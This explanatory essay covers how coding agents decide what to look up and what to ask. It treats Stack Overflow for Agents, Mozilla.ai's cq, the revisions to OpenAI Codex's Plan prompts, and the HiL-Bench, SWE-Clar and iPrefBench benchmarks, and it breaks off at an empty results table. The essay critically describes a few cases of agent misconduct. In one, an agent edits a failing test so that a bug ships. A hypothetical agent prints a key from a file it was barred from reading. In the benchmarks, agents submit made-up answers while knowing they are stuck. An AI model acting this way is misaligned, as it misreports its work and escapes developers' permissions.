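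Far fewer people now ask questions on Stack Overflow. Monthly questions fell about 98%, from more than 200,000 at the peak in 2014 to 3,862 in December 2025, according to *cq*, a 2026 blog post by Mozilla.ai about its project of that name. That is roughly the level of the site's first month. The post dates the start of the decline to around the release of ChatGPT. Neowin's *Stack Overflow is launching a version of itself for AI agents* also blames language models, but adds that some people blame the site's habit of closing basic questions. It puts the loss of traffic at about 50% over the last couple of years. These figures don't show how much each cause contributed, but they do suggest that people still read the archive much more than they add to it. Agents that rely on it will therefore find fewer and fewer answers about new software.

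### Stack Overflow for Agents

In *Announcing Stack Overflow for Agents* (2026), Stack Overflow describes how agents in separate sessions solve the same problems over and over. An agent in San Francisco spends 20 minutes finding its way around a change in some software, unaware that an agent in London solved the same problem five minutes earlier. The company's answer, released as a beta in June 2026, is an archive that agents can search and add to directly, without using a web page. It works in four steps:

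1. **Search.** The agent queries the archive when it plans a task, when it gets stuck, or before it tries something its model wasn't trained on. If it finds a tested answer, it uses that.
2. **Contribute.** If the archive has no answer and the agent solves the problem itself, it drafts a post and shows it to its user for review.
3. **Verify.** Agents and developers who later face the same problem report whether the solution worked, what they had to change, and under what conditions.
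4. **Accumulate.** These reports stay attached to the original post, along with votes and replies, so that the next agent can judge whether the solution suits its own case.

There are three kinds of post. A Question describes an unsolved problem, including what the agent has tried and what is still blocking it. A TIL ("today I learned") records how an agent found and fixed a fault, and what caused it. A Blueprint is a reusable design, with its trade-offs and the conditions under which it fails. Blueprints have to meet the highest standard, because a bad one could mislead every agent that builds the same kind of system.

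The service is useful when, for example, the complete tests crash because a public library changed last week and its manual doesn't mention the change. The agent can't find the explanation in the project, and the developer probably doesn't know it either, but another agent may have worked it out. A shared archive lets agents look up the answers to some of these problems, but it doesn't help with questions only the user can answer. Neither the test command nor the choice between the two sets of tests belongs there.

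It also creates a new kind of interruption. Each time an agent drafts a post, the developer has to check that it is correct and doesn't reveal private code. This work mostly benefits strangers, as the work of the volunteers on Usenet did. Someone who installed the service to be interrupted less might reasonably decline to review anything.

It isn't clear how strictly the service enforces human review of agents' drafts. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that publication requires human approval. Stack Overflow's announcement describes an instruction file that tells the agent to show its user the draft, which is a weaker safeguard. But each agent belongs to a person with a Stack Overflow account, so its record affects that person's reputation.

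Contributors earn reputation by checking other posts rather than by writing new ones. This discourages agents from flooding the archive, but it could encourage careless checking. A study of 3.9 million revisions on the original site found that some users made far more revisions than usual on days when they earned a badge. A quarter made no further revisions after their first revision badge. Agents that run on the same language model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent programmers.

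The company wants the new archive to show what different agents have tried, rather than lead everyone to a single official answer. This is closer to keeping four or five variants of a question, as Atwood suggested, than to closing duplicates. The announcement contains no rule for when many agents submit the same fix.

### Mozilla.ai's cq

Mozilla.ai began work on cq in March 2026, before Stack Overflow announced its service. The name comes from "colloquy" and is also the radio call that invites any station to respond. An agent queries cq before it starts unfamiliar work. In Mozilla.ai's example, another agent has already discovered that when the payment service Stripe rejects a request for exceeding its rate limit, it still reports success and puts the error in the body of the reply. The new agent learns this before it writes any code. When an agent discovers something new, it proposes an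 entry, which others later confirm or mark as out of date.

| | Stack Overflow for Agents | cq |
|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge is kept | A public archive run by the company, with a separate product for private knowledge | On one machine, within a team, or in a planned public commons |
| Who reviews new entries | The agent's user | A person, through a review screen |
| How entries gain trust | Votes and reports, tied to the owner's reputation | Confirmation by other agents, with confidence scores still at the idea stage |
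| Status in 2026 | Beta | Working prototype, open source |

The team store may be the more useful part of cq for everyday questions. If one developer's agent works out how to start a difficult set of tests, a colleague's agent can look up the method, and neither has to publish anything. An AGENTS.md file can also share the method, but Mozilla.ai considers such files too static. It wants entries that gain or lose trust as agents use them, so that agents would report failures if a test command became outdated.

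Andrew Ng, whose own project supplies agents with software documentation, proposes a simpler remedy in *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*. An agent that finds a mistake or gap while using documentation reports it to the maintainers, as Raymond and Moen ask human helpers to do. The correction then reaches everyone who reads the documentation, including people who don't know about archives for agents.

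### Reception and results

Stack Overflow's members disliked the new service. In *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, Velosa (2026) reports that the announcement on the site's discussion forum stood at minus 48 votes, as low as the request to abolish closing. Velosa thinks the problem is real but questions whether Stack Overflow is the right organization to solve it. InfoQ quotes another commentator, who asks how the service will stand out when anyone can collect knowledge for free.

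The votes measure members' opinion of the company's decision, not whether the archive helps agents. Stack Overflow's announcement and InfoQ's report give no results. Mozilla.ai, which was only starting to use cq on its own projects, gives none either. A useful test would compare agents with and without access to an archive on the same tasks. It would measure how often they found an answer, how often that answer worked, and how much time the user spent on questions and reviewing drafts. It should also count searches that missed an answer in the archive, because agents may vary as much as people in how they describe the same fault.

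## OpenAI Codex's planning instructions: facts to look up and choices to ask about

An agent can't learn from a shared archive what its own user wants, or when to stop reading the project and ask. Its developer can give it rules for this, and in January 2026 OpenAI wrote unusually detailed ones for Codex, its coding agent.

Codex has a Plan mode for tasks that are complex or hard to describe. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the user turns it on by typing "/plan" or pressing Shift+Tab, and Codex gathers context, asks clarifying questions and works out a plan before it writes any code. Anyone can read the instructions the language model receives for this mode, because OpenAI publishes Codex's source code. Copies such as *Agent IDE*, another developer's project based on Codex, keep the older versions. OpenAI revised the Plan instructions at least ten times between 19 and 30 January.

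### Two kinds of unknown

The first versions of OpenAI's prompt had one rule for all questions. A revision in the second half of January divided what an agent doesn't know into two kinds. The first is discoverable facts about the code or the system, such as which configuration file sets a time limit. The agent must search for these before it asks. The second is preferences and trade-offs, which concern what the user wants from the product and how they want it built. The agent should ask about these early, because the project often doesn't contain the answer. When several approaches would work, the agent shouldn't silently choose one.

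A single rule wouldn't work well for both facts and choices. If the agent always searched first, it would search the project for a budget that nobody wrote down, and if it asked whenever it was unsure, it would ask the user for the test command, which it could look up.

A search for a fact can fail. In OpenAI's *Plan prompt*, the agent may then ask in three situations:

- It found several plausible candidates.
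- It found nothing, and needs a name or some context from outside the project.
- The ambiguity turns out to be about what the product is meant to do.

The agent should list the candidates it found and recommend one. In an earlier, longer version of the instructions, if a search turned up a single best match, the agent was to use it without asking and record it in the plan as an assumption.

When the question is about a preference, the agent offers two to four mutually exclusive options and recommends one. Since 30 January, the list has always included an "other" option, according to *Commit graph*, a log of changes to Codex. If the user doesn't answer, the agent takes the recommended option and records it as an assumption, whereas Claude Code waits for the reply. OpenAI's rule avoids the wait, but a developer who doesn't answer hasn't agreed to the choice. They can still correct the assumption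 in the plan before any code changes.

### Which questions are allowed

By late January, the agent was supposed to ask many questions but no trivial ones. Under OpenAI's *Improve plan mode prompt*, each question must materially change the plan, confirm an assumption, or choose between meaningful trade-offs. It must also be one that no "non-mutating" command could answer.

OpenAI's *plan prompt*, a later revision whose title differs from the earlier one only in its small p, lists non-mutating actions that include reading and searching files, dry runs, and tests or builds that write only temporary files. Editing a file or running a program that reformats the code counts as doing the work. The agent can therefore run the quick tests in Plan mode, and it shouldn't ask the developer whether they pass. It can't start on the fix, even if the developer tells it to. Ibrahim (2026), in *prompt*, added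 that Codex must treat an order to do the work as a request to plan it.

This search-before-you-ask rule is stricter than Raymond and Moen's. They wanted evidence that the asker had looked, while OpenAI rules out any question whose answer the agent could have found, however long it looked. But OpenAI defines the permitted search by what it changes, without considering its cost. The complete tests count as non-mutating because they change no file that the project keeps, even though they take an hour of paid server time. The later revision softens the rule a little by requiring the agent to exhaust only "reasonable" exploration. A careful agent would conclude that an hour of paid time is not reasonable, but the instructions don't mention money.

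"Confirm an assumption" is also a loose condition. OpenAI even requires a "Confirm my understanding" question in each round so that the user can correct the agent early. That question is useful when the request is vague but needless when it is clear, because the answer will usually change nothing.

### From fewer questions to many

OpenAI's first Plan text, in *Add collaboration modes test prompts*, told the agent to ask "fewer, better questions" and to prefer a concrete proposal with stated assumptions. It also limited research to about 60 seconds, because the user was waiting. If the agent needed longer, it was supposed to ask whether the user wanted it to continue or would rather give it a hint. OpenAI removed this sensible instruction within days.

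On 19 January, a revision titled *Feat: plan mode prompt update* tightened the rule further. The agent could ask only when it was blocked on a decision that would materially change the plan, and could use the question tool at most five times. The split between facts and preferences then loosened the rule. The agent should now ask about a real trade-off even if it could assume a default, unless the user had said something like "use your best judgement".

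The next large revision cut the instructions from 221 lines to 41 and told the agent to ask many questions, in batches of four to ten. This didn't fit the original question tool, which Rao had designed in *Feat: request user input tool* to take one to three questions at a time, preferably one. OpenAI dropped the batch size before the end of the month. Asking six questions at once interrupts the user less than asking them separately, but some of the later questions may depend on the answers to the earlier ones.

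The required amount of searching also changed. For a while, the agent had to run at least two targeted searches, one for the exact term and one for a likely variant or synonym. A later revision removed both the minimum number and the requirement to search for a variant. Then, on 30 January, *plan mode* (Baumann, 2026) required at least one round of exploration before the first question, unless there was no project to explore.

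The variant search was worth keeping because the answer is often recorded in different words, as on Stack Overflow. Baumann's minimum is useful because it applies to preferences as well as facts. "Ask early" now means early in the conversation but after a first look, which may show that somebody has already written the preference down.

Later the same day, *Plan mode prompt* (Ibrahim, 2026) loosened the requirements for the finished plan. The plan no longer has to give exact file paths, but it must still list the assumptions and defaults the agent chose.

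This section describes the instructions as worded on 30 January 2026, and OpenAI has changed them since. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), a blog post by an outside writer, reports that the company reorganized the Plan and Default instructions in September.

### Assume and proceed

OpenAI wrote Execute mode, the opposite of Plan mode, at the same time. As OpenAI's *Collaboration Style* (2026) describes it, the agent in Execute mode works on a well-specified task from start to finish. If information is missing, the agent makes a sensible assumption instead of asking the user, continues, and briefly states the assumption at the end.

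| | Plan | Execute |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Search as far as is reasonable, then ask | Search for up to 60 seconds, then assume |
| A preference is missing | Ask early and offer options | Assume |
| The user doesn't respond | Take the recommended option | Treat the suggestion as accepted |
| Assumptions appear | In the plan, before the work | In the final message, after the work |

The first Plan text and the Execute text use the same example, in which the agent has checked the README and searched for a feature but hasn't found it. In Plan it asks whether it may keep looking, while in Execute it goes ahead with the most likely implementation and checks the result with a quick test.

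The two modes are compatible if the planning has gone well. OpenAI wants a plan to be "decision complete", so that whoever carries it out has nothing left to decide. This matters most for long jobs. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* presents a planning template very similar to one that let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. If Codex asked a question in the third hour of such a job, work could stop until the user came back.

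But some questions come up only during the work. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, gives an example in which someone tells the agent to get the tests passing. One test expects an order to total $42, and the program now produces $46.20. Either the program is wrong or the test is out of date, and the user knows which. The agent can't find out from the project, so it edits the test. Every test then passes, and the bug reaches customers.

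An agent following the Execute instructions would at least mention the edit in its final message, but a user who sees that all the tests pass may not read that far. The Execute text also makes no exception for assumptions that are hard to undo, such as a decision to drop support for an old system.

On 3 February OpenAI removed Execute from the modes users can see, though the file with its instructions was still in the code in April. That left Plan and Code, which was renamed Default. The same day, Cunningham (2026), in *Improve Default mode prompt*, told the agent in Default mode to favor execution and make assumptions first, and that the question tool was unavailable there. A user who didn't switch to Plan mode therefore got something close to Execute.

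The blog post on the September changes describes a preliminary version of Codex in which a question waits on the screen while the agent keeps working, and the user can answer it later or skip it. This removes much of the delay, which was the best argument for banning questions. The agent may still have to redo the work it did in the meantime if it guessed wrong. For unattended jobs, *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* suggests telling the agent in AGENTS.md to choose the most conservative interpretation and mark the decision in the code.

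All of these instructions show what OpenAI wants Codex to do, but OpenAI published no measurements with them to show whether it does. Most of the January revisions have no description, just the blank form that the company gives outside contributors. Cunningham does give a reason, to reduce the model's confusion about the modes, which suggests the model hadn't been following the earlier text reliably. An agent told never to ask trivia may still ask where the tests are, or guess, and finding out how often requires an experiment such as HiL-Bench.

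### Other coding agents

Google's coding agent has a similar mode. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* introduces a tool that lets the agent pause its research to ask about the user's goals or request missing information instead of guessing. This places questions in the middle of the research, whereas OpenAI has its agent explore first. The difference may be small in practice, because an agent in Plan mode can go back to reading between questions.

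Claude Code's question tool allows two to four ready-made options, the same range OpenAI chose for preferences. Trail of Bits' one-page instructions come closest to OpenAI's rule on facts, since they forbid questions that a quick, low-risk look would answer. "Quick" and "low-risk" are useful additions because they would rule out the hour on rented servers, which OpenAI's wording doesn't clearly do.

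Makers also try to prevent questions from coming up. GitHub (2026) describes a memory in Copilot CLI, its coding agent, that stores a project's conventions and the user's preferred approaches for later sessions. OpenAI asks users to include the goal, the context, the constraints, and what must be true when the work is done in a request. It also suggests that users with only a rough idea tell Codex to interview them.

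### Adding login to a web application

Suppose a bicycle repair shop has a web app where customers book repairs. The app's developer switches Codex to Plan mode and types, "Add login so customers can see their own bookings." The agent reads the project and ends up with eight questions. An asterisk marks the three hard cases.

| Question | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the database already have a table of customers? | Look up | The file that defines the database lists its tables |
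| 2. May the agent add a login library?* | Look up | AGENTS.md tells agents to use the framework's built-in features where possible |
| 3. Should customers log in with a password, a Google account or an emailed link? | Ask | All three would work, and the choice changes most of the plan |
| 4. Can people still book without an account? | Ask | The shop has to decide how much trouble a new customer will put up with |
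| 5. How long should a login last? | Assume and say so | The framework has a reasonable default, which is easy to change |
| 6. What address should the login page have? | Assume and say so | "/login" is the usual choice, and nothing depends on it yet |
| 7. Does the workshop's tablet still show the bookings page?* | Ask | An old comment in the code mentions the tablet, but only the mechanics know whether they use it |
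| 8. Has the shop set up a key for its email service?* | Ask, if it matters | The key would be in a file that the agent may not open |

The agent should ask questions 3, 4 and 7 together and hold back question 8. If the developer chooses Google accounts, the new login won't need to send email, so the developer won't have to answer question 8.

The agent can assume the answers to questions 5 and 6 because a mistake would be easy to fix, even though these questions are also about preferences, which under OpenAI's split it might be expected to ask about early. At a bank, the length of a login affects security, so the agent should ask. In either case, the agent writes the answer into the plan, where the shop's developer can read that logins will last two weeks and change it to two days.

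In Execute mode, the agent would have assumed an answer to every question it couldn't settle with a short search. It would probably have told the developer that it had chosen passwords. But it can report only the assumptions it has identified. If it had never read the comment about the tablet, the mechanics would have discovered the change when they saw a login page instead of their list of repairs.

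### Three hard cases

OpenAI divides unknowns by subject, into facts and preferences. But whether an agent should ask its user depends on whether a source it may consult has the answer. The two tests usually lead to the same decision, but not in questions 2, 7 and 8.

The agent doesn't need to ask whether to add a library, even though this is a preference, because the developer has already answered in AGENTS.md. OpenAI allowed for such cases in late January by describing preferences as things the agent can't derive from exploration. The company recommends writing engineering conventions and prohibitions in AGENTS.md, which Codex loads automatically, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. But a written preference covers only the cases its author had in mind. If the developer wants Google accounts and the framework doesn't support them, "where possible" no longer answers the question,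 and the agent should ask about adding a library. The agent should be even more careful with a preference it has only inferred from the user's past choices, which is the subject of iPrefBench.

The tablet is the reverse case, a fact that no search will reach because it is in a mechanic's head. OpenAI's rules permit the question, since the agent has looked and needs context from outside the project. The developer may not know either, so the agent should pass on what it found and say who could answer:

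> According to a comment from three years ago, the bookings page has to stay open for the workshop's tablet. Could you ask the mechanics whether they still use the tablet? If they do, I'll plan a separate login for it.

OpenAI tells the agent to take the recommended option when a question about a preference goes unanswered. That doesn't work here, because the mechanics may lose their list of repairs if the agent closes the page, and anyone can read the customers' bookings if it leaves the page open. The agent can plan everything else in the meantime, but the plan isn't decision complete until somebody has asked the mechanics.

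The answer should then go where the next agent will look. Anthropic's course material on plan mode describes teams that keep their official record in a ticket system such as Jira. Claude reads the record at the start of a session and writes the outcome back in the same session. If the developer's team worked this way, a note about the tablet would make the answer to question 7 a discoverable fact.

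The user can easily see some facts that the agent can't look up. OpenAI's instructions for Pair Programming, a third mode from January, let the agent ask the user to check the error messages in their browser or send a screenshot. This takes the user a few seconds, and the agent couldn't find the answer by searching.

The email key is in a file that the developer has closed to the agent. OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex: a sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask before acting. No source that the agent may consult contains the key, so this is a user-only question.

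OpenAI's planning instructions forbid questions that a non-mutating command could answer. Following that rule literally would be dangerous here. The agent might be able to run a small test that prints the key, which would answer the question without changing any project files but would get around the developer's restriction. The agent has to keep its search within its permissions, whatever the planning instructions require.

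The agent can ask for permission to open the file, or it can ask only whether the key is set up. Many projects include a sample settings file that lists the names of the keys without their values, and the agent should look there first. If it finds the name, the developer only needs to say whether that key is set up. The agent can then finish the plan without seeing the key itself.

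## HiL-Bench: coding agents that must explore before they know what to ask

OpenAI told Codex to look around a project before asking its first question, but published no evidence that exploring first helps. Some evidence comes from HiL-Bench, a benchmark released in April 2026 by Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies data for training them. Trinh and colleagues took 300 tasks that leading models could already do, withheld or muddled a few details in each, and gave agents a tool for asking about them. Half the tasks involve changing an existing program, and the rest involve answering a question about a database by writing a query in SQL, the usual database language.

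### The planted gaps

The tasks contain 1,131 gaps, or almost four each. Trinh and colleagues planted three kinds:

| Kind of gap | Share | In a programming task | In a database task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | No value for what a parser should return when it fails | A request to count "quick pit stops", with no time limit |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | An instruction to handle part of a version number "appropriately" | "Countries in the Middle East", a list that varies with who is asking |
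| Contradictory information | 22% | One requirement gives administrators a privilege that another source denies them | A request about northern California that names schools in the south |

Each gap had to be information that only the user could supply. Reviewers rejected a gap if an agent could work out the answer from the code, the database or the accompanying documents, or if an experienced programmer could fill it in by convention, such as three retries after a failed connection. They accepted details such as an exact color code or a timeout in milliseconds. In the programming tasks, the researchers merged the record of past changes into one entry so that the agent couldn't find the answer there.

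HiL-Bench includes only tasks that models almost never passed without the ask tool (at most 5% of the time) and that at least one model usually passed when given all the answers. So when an agent fails, the most likely reason is that it didn't get the missing information. In an ordinary project, the README or an old bug fix often contains the answer, but this filtering means that an agent in HiL-Bench can never find the missing value by searching harder.

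### From the first file to the question

The following task is invented, but it combines gaps that Trinh and colleagues describe. An education official types:

> List the overcrowded schools in northern California, including San Diego, with an overall rating above 7.

1. The agent reads the request. San Diego is in southern California, so the request contradicts itself, and the agent can ask about this at once.
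2. It opens the file that describes the database. The table of schools has columns for pupils and classrooms, but none that marks a school as overcrowded.
3. It searches the business definitions that come with the database and finds nothing about overcrowding. It now knows that it can't look up the threshold, so it asks, "How many pupils per classroom make a school overcrowded?" The tool returns the stored answer, "more than 30".
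4. It looks for the rating and finds seven columns with similar names. Nothing in the request suggested that there was more than one. It asks which column holds the overall rating.
5. It writes the query, runs it and submits the result.

The agent could have guessed at any of these points. If it had assumed a limit of 35 pupils, the query would have run without an error and produced a believable list of schools.

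The ask tool requires specific questions. It replies "irrelevant question" to "Could you explain the filters?" because that doesn't identify a specific piece of missing information. If the agent asks about overcrowding and ratings in the same question, the tool answers only one of them.

### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues combine question precision and question recall in one score, Ask-F1, which is their harmonic mean:

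Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and its precision is 4 out of 50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is therefore (2 × 0.08 × 0.80) / (0.08 + 0.80), or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, but the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with four questions would score 89%.

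The researchers chose this formula to stop agents from raising their score by asking about everything, but it only penalizes extra questions that don't address a real gap. Repeated questions about a real gap count as relevant, so an agent that asked about the same four gaps 50 times in different words would also score 89%. Ask-F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, but a user who can reply in ten seconds and would lose a day's work to a wrong assumption should care more about recall.

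### The gap between knowing and asking

Trinh and colleagues gave four models three attempts at each task and counted it as passed if any attempt succeeded. They compared agents that had all the information from the start with agents that had to ask for it:

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed with the ask tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
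| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
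| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The text gives slightly different best scores with the ask tool, 38% on database tasks and 12% on programming tasks.

An agent passes only if it resolves every gap in the task. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap would find all four in a typical database task in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. Claude passed 39% of tasks. This calculation is rough because it treats the gaps and the attempts as independent, but it suggests that missed questions explain most of the shortfall.

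The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, although each task had almost four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6 per database task, but many were too broad. All four models did worse on the programming tasks. According to the researchers, models have so much information about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual choice. In a database task, they are less likely to have a usual choice for what counts as a quick pit stop, so they detect the gap more easily.

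### Searching reveals which questions to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether an agent needs to explore before it asks. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with only the ask tool, so it couldn't inspect the tables, run a query or read the business definitions. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

Recall fell least for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself, and most for missing and ambiguous information. In the school example, the agent can spot the problem with San Diego immediately, but it can't ask which of the seven rating columns to use until it has found them.

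This adds a reason to search first that has little to do with saving time. An agent that searches finds questions it would never have thought of, as well as answers. For example, a developer who wants a bug fixed may not mention tests. The agent has a reason to ask which tests to run only after it opens AGENTS.md and finds two sets, one of which takes an hour on rented servers.

An agent told to ask all its questions before opening any files will therefore miss most of the important ones. This supports OpenAI's rule of exploring first, even for questions about preferences.

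The size of the drop may not generalize, because the experiment covered one model and only the database tasks, and the researchers had planted gaps that surface during exploration. In everyday requests, more of the gaps may be obvious from the start. The recall figure doesn't show whether Claude failed to notice the gaps or asked about them too vaguely. The tool rejects broad questions, and an agent that hasn't seen the columns would struggle to ask a precise one. A person, unlike the tool, might have answered "What do you mean by rating?" by naming the right column.

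### How exploration misled agents

Exploring also gave the agents more opportunities to go wrong. In the database tasks, confusing column names and loosely related definitions led them to settle on the wrong table or column before they realized that they should ask. GPT-5.4, for example, had to interpret the phrase "stable economic conditions". According to the business information, the column economic_resilience did not exist in the live database, but the agent used it in its query anyway. In another task, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind.

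A near match can do more harm than an empty search, because after an empty search the agent at least knows that something is missing. Stack Overflow members make a similar mistake when they close a new question because an older one looks the same. OpenAI's January instruction that Codex use a single best match without asking would encourage this error, although Codex would have to record the assumption in its plan.

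Searching more didn't solve the problem. Claude explored the most and processed up to five times as much text as the other models, but it often didn't run the query that mattered. In the programming tasks, it asked 4.7 questions per task, and only about a quarter were relevant.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the results, emphasizes that in 45% of the database runs where Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That was nine runs out of 20, and Claude had no ask tool in any of them. With the tool, it did the same in eight runs out of 20. The samples are too small to show much about Claude, but they suggest that noticing a gap and asking about it are separate skills.

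Elfeki and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned a further reward for the share of gaps it had found. The researchers report that its Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions in programming tasks. However, every task in HiL-Bench has gaps, so the model may partly have learned that there is always something to ask. Testing it on tasks with no gaps would show whether it can recognize when it doesn't need to ask.

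### When the code never has the answer

In the original experiments, every model ran inside the same agent software, SWE-agent. A month later, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested products that developers use, including Claude Code and Codex. With default settings, Claude Code passed 3% of the tasks and Codex passed 7%. Both rarely used their question tools. Some products discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started work.

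The researchers then added detailed instructions about asking. One version told the agent to ask when it couldn't resolve something from the codebase, which is close to the search-before-you-ask rule. When they replaced this with a ban on inferring answers from the code, Claude Code's pass rate rose by 22% in relative terms, but Codex's changed little. When the instructions combined the ban with a warning that the agent "MUST ask" or fail the task, Codex's pass rate rose from 7% to 53%, and its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. Claude Code's pass rate was only 12% with that wording, and 15% at best.

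Copying these instructions into an ordinary project would be a mistake. In HiL-Bench, the files never contain the missing answer, so permission to rely on them can only hurt the score. In a project whose README gives the test command, an agent under the same ban would ask the developer for it anyway. Still, the result shows that "search first" can lead an agent to treat a weak hint in the code as an answer.

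The simulated user further limits the results because a sensible question that the researchers didn't foresee counts against the agent. The simulated user also failed to recognize about 9% of the questions that human reviewers considered relevant. The score doesn't distinguish a vague question from a request for something the task already supplied, though the two problems need different fixes.

The models in the table are also out of date. On Scale Labs' October 2026 leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads HiL-Bench with 79.67, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (66.89) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (65.32). These are probably pass rates over three attempts, which Trinh and colleagues used to rank models in June, when the best score was 27.67. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. Even so, it is no longer safe to say that leading agents can't tell when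 to ask. The result of the experiment without database access is more likely to hold for newer models, because even a stronger model can't read columns it has no access to.

### SWE-Clar: when the client holds the requirements

An agent in HiL-Bench has most of what it needs and lacks a few details. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, study nearly the opposite case, in which a client wants new software and only the client knows most of the requirements. They based 100 tasks on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent plays the freelancer. It reads the materials, questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, and then builds the software without further help. It passes only if the software meets every requirement the researchers test.

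There is some code to search, but not much that helps. Li and colleagues supply starter projects, some of which already run, but none of these meets any of the 512 requirements. The researchers gave two of their nine models different amounts of information:

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna passed | GLM-5.3 Flash passed |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the materials | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus a client to question | 49% | 39% |
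| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Without a client, Luna still scored 41% when the researchers quizzed it about the requirements, so it could infer a fair amount from the materials and general knowledge, but rarely enough to finish a job. Questioning the client helped far more, but when the agents chose to stop, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, passed 67% of the tasks.

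Searching also helps the agent less here in working out what to ask. An agent that finds seven rating columns in a database has a reason to ask which one to use, but a starter project for a booking service may contain nothing that prompts it to ask which cancellations qualify for a refund. The agent has to know from other projects that refund rules tend to have exceptions. It also can't ask the client to list every requirement, because the client responds by asking which part of the job to discuss first. That reply is more like real conversation than HiL-Bench's "irrelevant question".

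A supervisor agent checked each of the simulated client's replies before the freelancer saw it. The supervisor ran on the same model as the client (GPT-5.6 Luna) and sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for correction. About 300 of those 561 replies were wrong. Without this check, some coding agents would have asked the right question but built the wrong software because the client's answer was wrong.

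In HiL-Bench, new gaps keep appearing while an agent builds, but Luna and Flash did much worse when Li and colleagues let them alternate between asking and coding. Luna passed 26% of the tasks instead of 49%, and Flash 13% instead of 39%. The researchers suspect that the agents mixed up old assumptions with newer answers. Both models were among the lower scorers, so a stronger one might do better.

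The two benchmarks are compatible on this point because the agents in SWE-Clar could read the materials before and between their questions, and only had to hold off on writing code. Together, the results support reading first, then asking, then building. But some questions will still come up after building has started. In the real Upwork conversations, 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came out in the first quarter of the exchange. An agent that stopped asking at that point would have had to guess the rest.

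## iPrefBench: what an agent can infer from a user's history and what it must ask

In HiL-Bench the files never contain the missing answer, and in SWE-Clar they contain little of it, so neither benchmark is a good test of whether an agent recognizes when it doesn't need to ask. Ning and colleagues at Ohio State University and Apple designed iPrefBench, released in October 2026, to test this. They wrote 130 incomplete requests for an agent that operates an iPhone, and gave the agent a log of what the phone's owner had done before. The log contains some of the missing details, and only the owner knows the rest.

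The owner, an invented person called Jordan Avery, has left 3,051 events in 26 imitation apps for restaurant bookings, banking, workouts and the like. Before it starts, the agent receives the whole log of these events as text, with a date and a short description for each. It then works from screenshots and can send Jordan a question at any point. A simulated user replies, using a profile of Jordan and the facts the researchers chose for that request.

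### Habits leave traces

Suppose Jordan says, "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow." The agent needs to know the restaurant, the time and the number of people. It can identify the restaurant from Jordan's past reservations without asking. It has to ask what time Jordan wants to eat and how many people are coming, because the reservations don't show either for tomorrow.

Ning and colleagues explain the split by what a personal assistant could know. Stable preferences and habits leave traces in past activity, while the details of the current occasion don't. An agent can therefore start by considering whether a missing detail describes the person or the occasion. This is only a rule of thumb, because an occasion can leave traces too. If Jordan had texted two friends that morning about dinner at 7:30, the agent could find the time and the party size in those messages.

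The average request leaves out about two details that the agent can infer and 0.89 that it must ask about. In 54 of the 130 requests, the agent can infer every missing detail from the log and doesn't need to ask anything. In 35 tasks, the agent has to use a preference shown in one app to complete a task in another, for example using Jordan's restaurant ratings to book a table.

Eight reviewers checked the source of each missing detail. Where evidence of a habit was weak or mixed, they edited the log until the habit was clear, which makes the log tidier than a real history. For details that only Jordan knows, they chose values that differed from the app's pre-filled ones where they could, so that an agent would seldom succeed by accepting the default, though real defaults are often right.

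### Completing the actions but missing the details

Ning and colleagues report question recall and precision separately instead of combining them as Ask-F1 does. A message that asks for a time and a party size counts as two requests. The published scores for Claude Opus 5, 44.2% recall and 65.8% precision, are consistent with the model obtaining 50 of the 113 ask-only details (50/113) with 76 requests (50/76).

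| Agent | Actions completed | Tasks fully right | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
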